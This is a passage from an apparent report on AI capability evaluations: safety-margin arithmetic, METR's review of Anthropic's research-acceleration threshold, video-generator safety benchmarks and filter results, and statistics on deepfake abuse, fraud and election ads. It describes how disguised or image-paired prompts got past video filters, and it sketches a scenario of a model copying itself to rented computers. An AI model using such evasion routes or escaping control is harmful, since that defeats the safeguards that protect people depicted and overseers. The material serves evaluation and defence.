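If a round of tests every three months catches the ability 90% of the time, the average delay in detecting it is 1.8 months, compared with 1.5 months for a monthly round that catches it half the time. Frequent weak tests can therefore do as well as occasional strong ones, but only if a test that misses the ability this month might catch it next month. Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test keeps giving the same result, which is often realistic. If an agent failed because the testers didn't give it a tool it needed, running the same test again won't help.

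These numbers are illustrative, and evaluators would struggle to measure the sensitivity of real tests. They would also need a separate estimate for each domain, because dangerous abilities don't all fit on one scale.

### How large a margin to leave

How far below the capability threshold a developer should set its alert threshold depends on how long the developer might take to notice the ability, how long the protections take to build, and how much ability the tests fail to draw out. For an ability that grows at a steady exponential rate:

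Margin = 2^((t + b)/d) × g

Here, t is the time between tests, b is the time needed to build the protections, d is the doubling time, and g is how many times better the model performs with the best elicitation.

As an invented example, suppose ability doubles every 3.6 months, the developer tests every three months, protections take three months to build, and better elicitation later doubles the model's performance. The margin is 2^(6/3.6) × 2, or about 6.3. If the capability threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, the alert should go off at about 6.3 hours.

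The developer could need all of that margin, even if it seems excessive. A model that scores 6.3 hours can already manage 12.6 hours with better elicitation. If it reached this score just after a round of tests, the developer won't find out for three months, and then needs three more to build the protections. By then the newest model can manage 40 hours.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

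| Change to the example | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| The developer tests every month | 4.3 |
| The protections already exist | 3.6 |
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 3.6 |
| Ability doubles every 2.5 months | 10.6 |
| One round of tests misses the ability | 11.3 |

Building the protections early reduces the safety margin needed more than testing monthly does, and it helps even if the tests are poor. If one round of tests misses an ability, the margin needed nearly doubles. This is a good reason to run several different kinds of test, which are less likely to all miss the same ability.

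Large margins have drawbacks. In the example, if a test takes place just as a model reaches the alert threshold, the protections will be ready three months before anyone needs them. Staff who have seen several early alerts that were not followed by any danger may also take the next one less seriously. Bova and colleagues warn that people under a tight deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false alarm and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

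The calculation also works only on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as time horizons, and not on the percentage of virology questions a model gets right. It assumes that the first warning comes well below the threshold, but OpenAI's warning about Astra came later than that.

### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

Sarma and colleagues consider AI speeding up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. One way for Anthropic to meet its threshold for this speed-up is to double its pace of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that further acceleration must also seem likely. Anthropic compares its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with its fastest sustained progress without such help. It also counts a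 doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence on this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on it full-time for more than eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

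The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

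METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic may still have met the threshold, because the policy doesn't require automation to explain the whole doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

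METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

The redactions are a larger problem. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders therefore can't assume the full report would settle the matter.

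Anthropic's own estimates have also differed. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

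In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it announced in an amended prospectus for investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it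 had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible because the first covers only Claude Mythos 5.2.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the doubling has already happened. The public data can't settle this, since the estimate is 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could be below or above two. Anthropic was probably right not to wait for a clearer measurement. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and in its November 2 filing the company acknowledged that it had noticed one only afterwards. However, a decision that depends on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic's redactions include its forecasts.

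If the company did cross the threshold by July 15, its announcement came almost four months later. By METR's latest estimate, that is long enough for time horizons to double.

Cotra also explains why a doubling of overall progress is a late warning. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, rising to perhaps ten now that researchers are using up the easy ideas faster.

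On the same assumptions, AI that quadrupled the researchers' effective labour would speed up overall progress by only 50%. A company could therefore get an earlier warning by tracking how much faster its researchers work, but this is hard to measure. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the calculated figure, but this match is weak evidence because such reports may be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting reliable answers to such questions.

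### Whether warnings change decisions

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, but its policy describes plans for this stage. They include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, systematically assessing alignment, and doing more ambitious security research. In the November 10 filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On December 2, Anthropic still described the policy as a voluntary framework.

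In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object that thresholds of this kind can fail even when evaluators do their job. Companies and governments can argue about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and put off acting until they agree. Outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. And if a company's competitors keep going, commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint.

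One proposal is for governments to prepare for many possible crises without first agreeing on which is most likely. For example, officials could imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers, then ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone had the legal power to shut it down. The UK government ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

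In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 kinds of government response they had identified. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They made the ratings themselves and treat them as illustrations. But a government that knows who is in charge needs less time to respond, and so can work with a smaller safety margin. This kind of planning can add to testing but can't replace it, because the government still has to notice the problem.

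The best evidence on whether companies act on outside warnings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent organisations. They judged that 179 findings about particular models or developers involved a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

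Companies may have fixed some of the problems behind the other 86% of warnings without announcing it, especially if the details would help attackers, or may have credited their own staff with the discovery. But if companies don't say what they changed, evaluators can't easily check whether the fix worked. Governments did little more in public. The Belfer Center researchers looked for effects on policy in a larger set of 211 adverse findings and documented some for 40 of them, only one of which involved binding action.

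Companies sometimes act on their own tests, as OpenAI did with Astra and gpt-oss, but in both cases OpenAI both ran the tests and decided how to respond to the results.

Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as medicine, energy and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal rules for access, for how companies must respond to findings, and for checking that problems have been fixed. Mowshowitz suggests that, as a more immediate step, Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. If Congress kept the report confidential, officials could examine the evidence without giving other developers the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

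## How video generators work and how they are tested

A video generator is a model that produces video, now usually with sound, from text, images, audio or other video. Tests of language models mostly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm, for example by breaking into a network. With video generators, the harm usually comes from the clip itself, which might show a real person doing something they never did. Evaluators therefore concentrate on what the clips contain, and have to check moving images and sound as well as words.

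### From noise to a finished clip

Most modern generators of images, sound and video use a method called latent diffusion, according to Google's *Veo*, the technical report on its Veo 3 model. Developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress a clip into a much smaller set of numbers, called a latent, and then restore the clip. Eight seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames a second contain about 1.2 billion numbers. If the encoder makes the clip eight times smaller in height and width and four times smaller in time, and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining point, the latent contains about 25 million. A model learns more efficiently from latents than from raw pixels.

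One risk is that a video generator may reproduce parts of its training clips. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that produce or interpret video and found that the generators had generally memorised little, but VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced watermarks from copyrighted training videos. Google filters Veo's training clips for safety and removes near-duplicates, which makes copying less likely.

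The model then learns to remove noise. Software mixes the latent of a real clip with random numbers:

z_s = √(1 − s)·z + √s·ε

Here z is the clean latent, ε is the random noise, and s is the share of noise, from 0 for a clean clip to 1 for pure noise. A transformer, the type of network language models also use, receives the noisy latent and the clip's caption and learns to estimate the noise.

To make a new clip, the generator starts with pure noise. In each pass, the transformer estimates the noise and the software removes some of it, until a clean latent is left. In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two open models for 50 passes each to make clips of 49 frames, or about six seconds. Because each pass covers the whole clip, the model can keep a face or a room consistent throughout. It can also produce a meaning that develops over the clip and appears in no single frame.

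The prompt steers every pass. A common technique, classifier-free guidance, makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε₀ + w·(ε₁ − ε₀)

ε₀ is the estimate without the prompt, ε₁ is the estimate with it, and w is the strength of the guidance. If w is 1, the generator simply uses the estimate with the prompt. If w is 5, the prompt changes the estimate five times as much, so the clip follows it more closely but usually varies less from one attempt to the next.

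A prompt leaves most of a scene unspecified, and the model fills in those details, which can produce harm the user didn't ask for. Google gives the example of a user who requests a video of a civil conflict and gets extreme gore. Google also had Veo 3 make 16 videos for each of 140 professions and found that the people in them tended to have lighter skin when the prompt didn't mention race.

Users can also guide the model with an image, for instance as the first frame, which is the easiest way to put a real person's likeness in a video. Ma and colleagues describe a user who supplies pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of them hugging. The pictures and the request are harmless, but the clip shows an event that never happened. Filters that examined only the text or only the image failed about 80% of the time in seven of the benchmark's ten categories.

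Veo 3 removes noise from the sound and the picture together, which helps spoken words match mouth movements. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 also generates both at once, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The new risk is a recognisable voice saying something its owner never said. OpenAI's filters for its Sora generator read transcripts of the sound track, but a transcript doesn't show whose voice a clip imitates. OpenAI concedes in *Creating with Sora safely* that perfect protections for audio are difficult. A newer Google model, Gemini Omni Flash, can change what people say in an existing video. Google DeepMind is restricting this ability for now, according to the model's summary document, or model card, *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026).

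In the last step, the decoders turn the latents back into frames and a sound wave. A filter can check the finished clip only after this step. Anyone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can skip that check.

### The leading systems in December 2026

Arena (2026) ranks generators by asking people which of two clips they prefer. On December 1, after almost a million votes on 51 models, three versions of Google's Gemini Omni Flash held the top three places. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, came fourth, followed by Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. The newest Gemini version, 1.2, led the runner-up by 27 points. If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, viewers would prefer the leader's clip to the runner-up's only about 54% of the time.

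The best open model, MiniMax H3, scored about 77 points below the leader, which means viewers would choose its clip over the leader's about 39% of the time. Its score was 95% of the leader's, but that percentage understates the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which ranks clips made from an image, places H3 second, just behind Seedance 2.0 and just ahead of the first Gemini Omni Flash. Another open-weight generator, Lightricks' LTX-2, ranks much lower. The best generator that people can run without anyone's filters is somewhat worse than the best closed one, but good enough to compete with it.

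OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. The website and app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on the model. A spokesperson told Engadget that the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the world to advance robotics.

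OpenAI could withdraw Sora because it ran the model on its own computers. Lightricks can't withdraw an open-weight model such as LTX-2 in the same way.

### Harm that no single frame shows

Many filters examine a video one frame at a time. In *TrajShield* (2026), a paper on protecting video generators from misuse, the risk that such a filter can detect is:

R = max S(vₜ), for t = 1 to T

A clip has T frames, v₁ to v_T. S is 1 if a frame is harmful on its own and 0 if it isn't, and R is the highest S of any frame in the clip. A clip has temporal harm if R is 0 but the sequence of frames is harmful.

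The formula also shows why better image recognition can't solve the problem. The maximum of a set of numbers is the same in any order, so this kind of filter gives the same score to a clip played forwards, backwards or shuffled. For example, a video of a woman putting a stranger's lost wallet back into his bag shows a theft when played backwards. The frames are identical, but if the woman is a real person, the reversed clip is a false accusation. To detect the difference, a checker has to compare frames and take their order into account.

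Miao, Zhu and colleagues, in *T2VSafetyBench*, the first broad safety benchmark for video generators, distinguished three kinds of temporal harm in 2024:

- **Sequential action:** each stage of a movement looks innocent, but the whole movement doesn't.
- **Dynamic variation:** one thing gradually turns into another, and the change is what offends. One of the benchmark's prompts has a man turn into a pig while eating a burger.
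- **Coherent context:** separate elements acquire a harmful meaning when they follow one another. In the benchmark's example, a billboard in Times Square shows the first half of a swear word and then the second half.

Rapid flashes in a video can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, even if each frame is only a plain bright or dark screen. Potter and colleagues list this separately, as physical harm, but it also meets the definition of temporal harm.

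A checker that looks at only some of the frames can also miss flashes if its samples fall at the same point in the flash cycle. Suppose a five-second clip flashes four times a second, and the checker takes ten frames half a second apart. Exactly two flashes pass between one sample and the next, so all ten frames could show the same bright screen. Looking at more frames would fix this, and simple software could then measure how often the brightness changes without understanding the picture. That makes flashing easier to detect than most temporal harm. The reversed theft would be hard to recognise even with every frame, because the checker would have to understand what the people in the clip are doing.

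### The first benchmark and its expiry date

T2VSafetyBench contained 5,151 prompts in 14 categories, some from real users and some written by a language model. Miao and colleagues used 689 of them to test nine video generators, including early versions of Kling and Luma. They gave GPT-4o one frame per second of video and asked whether the clip was unsafe. They also recruited 60 volunteers to watch the full clips.

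No generator was the safest in every category. By the volunteers' ratings, the average share of unsafe clips ranged from 19% for Open-Sora-Plan to 62% for Open-Sora. Open-Sora-Plan did well largely because it was a weak generator. When asked for a celebrity, for example, it often produced an unrecognisable person. Miao and colleagues warned that better generators would probably be more dangerous unless their safeguards improved too.

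The method is also outdated. Miao and colleagues considered one frame a second sufficient because the generators of 2024 produced only slow, subtle changes. Seedance 2.0 can generate a sequence of shots in a single run, so sampling at that rate could miss a whole shot.

### VMDT in detail

Potter and colleagues published VMDT in November 2025. Its safety test for generators has 780 prompts in 13 categories. Eleven of the categories, such as violence, nudity, drug use and political propaganda, also apply to still images. The other two are temporal risk and physical harm.

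The researchers wrote direct requests, which ask for something harmful openly, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a form that seemed harmless but kept the same aim. They then calculated two rates:

- The **bypass rate** is the share of requests that the system neither refuses nor blocks.
- The **harmful generation rate** is the share of all requests that end in a harmful clip.

They tested four open generators and three commercial ones. GPT-4o judged ten frames from each clip, all of which were shorter than ten seconds.

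| Generator | Bypass rate, direct | Harmful rate, direct | Bypass rate, disguised | Harmful rate, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 (open) | 100% | 34% | 100% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B (open) | 100% | 45% | 100% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 (open) | 100% | 46% | 100% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 (open) | 100% | 46% | 100% | 19% |
| Luma | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% |
| Pika | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% |
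| Nova Reel | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% |

The open generators never refused a request. Pika, a commercial system, refused almost nothing and had the highest rate of harmful videos, so commercial systems aren't necessarily safer. Amazon's Nova Reel did best, although an appendix to the paper lists Luma as the safest.

Nova Reel's advantage came mainly from blocking requests. It let through 19% of the direct requests, and 8% of all direct requests produced a harmful clip. So about 42% of the requests it let through produced a harmful clip, roughly the same rate as for the open generators. The comparison is rough, because the requests that pass a filter may differ from those it stops. But it suggests that the generator behind the filter was not much safer than the others.

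Disguised requests got past the commercial filters more often than direct ones, but they produced fewer harmful clips on six of the seven generators. Potter and colleagues think the rewritten scenes were too complicated for the models. Nova Reel was the exception, and its harmful rate rose slightly because so many more requests got through. If it had turned disguised requests into harmful clips as reliably as direct ones, its harmful rate on them would have been about 23% rather than 11%. A better generator behind the same filter could produce about twice as many harmful clips from these disguised requests.

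Luma and Nova Reel blocked many requests for sexual content but few in the temporal risk and physical harm categories. The generators still produced relatively few harmful videos in the temporal risk category, because they were poor at generating scenes that have to develop coherently over many frames.

### Size, skill and the newer models

In VMDT, Potter and colleagues report no correlation between safety and model size among models that interpret video and answer in text. They didn't make the comparison for video generators, so the finding may not apply to them. The limited evidence on generators concerns skill rather than size, and most of it suggests that more skilful generators produce more harm if nothing stops them.

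Ma and colleagues tested five older generators on 392 inputs, each pairing a harmless image with a text prompt so that together they might lead to a harmful clip. GPT-4o scored the results for harm, and another model scored how well they followed the prompt. CogVideoX had the highest average on both measures, 44.5 for harm and 66.8 for prompt-following. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest, 17.1 and 46.9. Kling had the second-lowest harm score (24.7) but followed prompts fairly well (59.8), so a generator can be reasonably capable without being among the most harmful. Both commercial systems had filters that rejected some requests.

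Results for current generators are much worse. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that produce video with sound, using requests that combined at least two of text, images, audio and video. When a request's harmful purpose was explicit, LTX-2 produced the harmful content 96% of the time, daVinci-MagiHuman 88%, MiniMax H3 82%, and Seedance 2.0, which has commercial safeguards, 31%.

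The open generators in VMDT had harmful rates of 34% to 46% on direct requests, about half as high. The two benchmarks use different requests and judging methods, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the difference is what you would expect if models had become much better at making what people ask for and open ones still rarely refused. The difference between Seedance 2.0 and the open systems again suggests that safeguards matter more than the generator's tendencies.

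### How well automatic judges agree with people

Most of these scores come from an AI judge, because watching thousands of clips takes a long time and many are upsetting. In T2VSafetyBench, the correlation between GPT-4o's and the volunteers' ratings was above 0.75 in most categories. It was lowest, at 0.627, for the kind of temporal harm in which separate elements combine into a harmful meaning.

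The judge's main problem in that category was false alarms. For all nine generators, GPT-4o flagged more of these clips than the volunteers did. For Pika, it flagged 43%, compared with the volunteers' 18%. GPT-4o was instructed to judge only the frames, but it also received the prompts, and knowing what the user wanted may have led it to find a meaning that the clip didn't convey.

For VMDT, two researchers reviewed 435 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 85.5% of them on average. Agreement was 96% for nudity but only 77% for physical harm and 72% for violence and weapons. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers assessed the judge's verdicts without first giving their own.

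Agreement was also high for temporal risk, at 93%. The generators in VMDT rarely produced temporal harm, which may explain why this figure seems to contradict the earlier benchmark. It is easy to agree that a failed clip is harmless, so the figure doesn't establish that the judge would recognise a harmful one. Each percentage is also based on only about 33 clips, because the 435 decisions were spread over 13 categories.

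Errors of this size matter most for the safest systems. Nova Reel, for example, let through 37% of all requests. If the judge was wrong about 14.5% of the resulting clips, its errors affected about 5% of all requests, or about half the 10% it counted as harmful. Small differences between well-protected generators are therefore weak evidence that one is safer than another.

Sound makes clips harder to judge. Jiang and colleagues had three newer AI models judge each clip, but all three agreed on only 62% of the clips. Three human experts each rated all 32,592 clips, and all three agreed on 96%, so the researchers based their results on the experts' ratings.

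Despite the 62% figure, the newer judges may have been as accurate as VMDT's. Three judges who were each right 85.5% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would all agree about 63% of the time, and their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. But Jiang and colleagues found that the judges failed to recognise harm that came from picture and sound together, and a vote can't correct a weakness that all the judges share. Evaluators can use automatic judges to sort clips and compare versions of a model, but they still need people to check clips for temporal harm and harm that depends on sound.

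### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is the only one of three developers' safety documents that includes numerical results. Outside testers from OpenAI's red-teaming network tried to make the system produce forbidden content. OpenAI then ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and measured how well its filters sorted the resulting clips.

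| Category | Unsafe clips blocked | Harmless clips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without use of a likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content with use of a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

These numbers measure the filters, not the generator, so they can't be compared directly with the harmful rates in VMDT. They also cover harmless clips that the filters blocked by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 clips break the rule on violence. Filters with these error rates would miss 49 of them and block 2,970 harmless clips. Stricter filters would catch some of the 49 but would probably block more harmless clips too. The real number of false alarms is likely to be lower, since most ordinary requests are far less difficult than the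 ones OpenAI tested.

OpenAI's filters check frames, descriptions of the scene and audio transcripts, and a custom-trained reasoning model reviews the result. A good description of a scene could reveal temporal harm, but OpenAI doesn't report how well the system detected temporal harm or imitated voices. OpenAI relied mostly on rules to control the use of people's likenesses. At launch it blocked videos of real people who had not consented, did not let users generate videos of public figures from text, and restricted uploads of realistic images of people.

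Google's documents on Veo 3 cover a wider range of dangers but contain almost no safety figures. Separate teams tested the model during development and before release, and Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) adds that internal and external specialists took part in red-teaming. Google reports that its filters "effectively reduced" violations but doesn't give the level before or after.

Google tested Veo 3 for some of the dangerous capabilities it looks for in language models, which is unusual for a video generator. Testers checked whether Veo 3 could make tutorials on basic hacking skills, viral clips that would raise money for an AI system, or training data for harmful robots. They also asked it for labelled diagrams of nuclear and explosive devices, and for fake footage of attacks that could cause panic. Google found little evidence of danger. Veo 3 rendered text badly, made technical mistakes,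 and tended to use dramatic camera angles that would make a fake look staged. Its deepfakes (fake videos of real people) were quite good, but worse than those from dedicated tools.

Nearly all of these findings depend on the model being bad at something, so they might no longer hold for the next model. Yet the model card for Gemini Omni Flash, which Google DeepMind published a year later, contains no results from such tests. It lists automated and human evaluations, red-teaming by specialists outside the development team, automated red-teaming and an ethics review, without giving their results.

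| | Sora 2 | Veo 3 | Gemini Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | May 2025 | May 2026 |
| Red-teaming | External network | Internal and external specialists | Specialists outside the development team, and automated |
| Safety figures | Filter accuracy in six categories | Almost none | None |
| Tests for help with weapons or hacking | Not reported | Results in words | Not reported |
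| Results for temporal harm or flashing | None | None | None |
| Measures on real people | Consent rules and limits on uploads | Deepfake tests | Limits on changing speech |

Gemini Omni Flash accepts audio and video as well as text and images, so users can give it a real person's face or voice in more ways than they could with Veo 3. Google DeepMind disclosed less about Omni Flash than about Veo 3, and it postponed publishing results on how well the new model generates and edits video until it offered the model to developers and businesses. The model card doesn't report how often the model produces harmful clips.

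## The harm generated video does, and how well it can be detected

Tests before release measure what a video generator will make on request. Researchers depend on charities, police and election monitors to learn what people have actually done with generated video, and each of these groups sees only part of the harm.

### Sexual imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to have them removed. In 2025 its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse, up from 13 in 2024 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). The videos often showed real, recognisable children. A slightly later count was 3,443, of which 65% fell into the gravest category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse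 material online*, 2026).

An abuser can give a generator an ordinary picture of a child as the first frame. Someone with an open-weight model can also train it on abuse imagery. The UK has banned adapting models to produce such imagery and sharing the results, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

Video accounted for all of the 2025 growth in the AI child sexual abuse material that IWF found. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Since there were almost no videos in 2024, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025, but it rose sharply in 2026. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 AI images, not counting videos, in the first half of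 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

These figures count what analysts found, not the number of children harmed or the amount of material that exists. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so a few prolific people can change the total. According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), 491 reports to IWF in 2025 contained realistic AI material, up from 193 the year before. Those 491 reports contained about 16 items each on average, and made up about 0.16% of the 312,030 reports of all kinds that IWF confirmed that year.

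Analysts also can't see what people share in private chats, though children's own reports reveal a little of it. By early October 2026, a service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down had received 420 reports that year of pictures the children thought someone had faked or altered, more than the 397 in all of 2025.

The IWF's figures don't cover adults, whose faces people also put into pornographic clips without their consent. Adult victims are harder to count because an analyst usually can't tell from a clip whether the person in it agreed.

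### Fraud and live impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints of AI-related internet crime, with losses of $893 million. These complaints account for 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. The figure therefore leaves out victims who never realised that a face or voice was fake, so the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be counted. Some victims may also have blamed AI wrongly. The total includes emails written by chatbots and cloned voices on the phone, and the FBI doesn't say how much of the money was stolen with the help of video.

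Two kinds of fraud in the report depend directly on impersonation. In distress scams, criminals clone a relative's voice and pretend that the relative is in an emergency. Victims reported losing just over $5 million this way. In employment fraud, applicants use a fake voice or face in an online job interview. SecureWorld's *FBI* puts those losses at about $13 million, but adds that the applicants often want access to the company's network more than money. The figure would not include the cost of a later break-in.

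Together, these two kinds of fraud made up only about 2% of AI-related losses. Fake video may also be used in investment and romance scams, where victims lose far more, but the FBI's data don't show whether it is.

A live call is technically harder to fake than a clip. Most video generators work on a whole clip at once, so they can't react to what the other person says. An impostor can instead use software that changes the face in each webcam frame as it arrives. Generators are also getting faster. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, cite LTX-Video, an open model that made five seconds of video in two seconds on one Nvidia chip. That is faster than playback, but in a conversation the first frames of a reply must also appear within a fraction of a second.

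### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024, mainly because hardly anyone had bought such ads before. That multiple implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024.

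Researchers tracking the ads counted fewer before the vote. In early October, Franz and Ridout were following almost 170 (*We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026). Ten days later, Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had found more than 220, most of which didn't tell viewers about the AI. No federal rule covers the use of AI in political ads (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

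The Wesleyan count includes any ad with AI-generated material, whether that is an invented speech by an opponent or just a synthetic background. Counts of paid ads also miss clips that people post for free. Spending measures how widely campaigns showed an ad, not whether anyone believed it.

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have worked very well. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans lost heavily overall. This makes a very large effect unlikely. But nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the ads, and a fake that lowered a candidate's vote share by one percentage point wouldn't be noticeable in these results. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how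 to use AI.

### What video adds to text and still images

A video can show a person doing and saying something, while a still image shows only a moment and readers of a text have to trust its description. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Wittenberg and colleagues tested how much this matters. They showed 7,609 Americans political messages from 72 clips, either as video or as a detailed transcript, and compared them with people who saw neither. People were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw the video, but the video changed their attitudes only slightly more than the transcript did.

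These clips were ordinary video. If the result also holds for generated video, then generated video is more dangerous as false evidence than as better advertising. That fits the midterms fairly well, because voters know that an ad is trying to persuade them.

Warning viewers that a video is fake can fail to undo the damage to the person shown. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, after warning some of them that the video was fake. Many of those who were warned still used the confession to judge whether the person was guilty, even when they believed the warning.

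### Whether people can recognise generated video

Researchers usually test how well people can detect generated video by showing them a mix of real and generated clips and asking which are which. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, used everyday scenes, such as cooking or cats playing. Sarfraz and colleagues used nature, film and historical footage. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used wars, disasters and other public events. They gave each generator the first frame of a real clip and a description of what happened, as a hoaxer might start from a news photo. *FakeParts* (2025) used real videos that AI had changed only in part, along with some fully generated ones.

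| Experiment | Viewers | Fakes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FakeParts* | 80 people | Partial edits, and generators such as Veo 2 | 75% of all clips |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 people with no professional experience in AI or video | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 60% of all clips |
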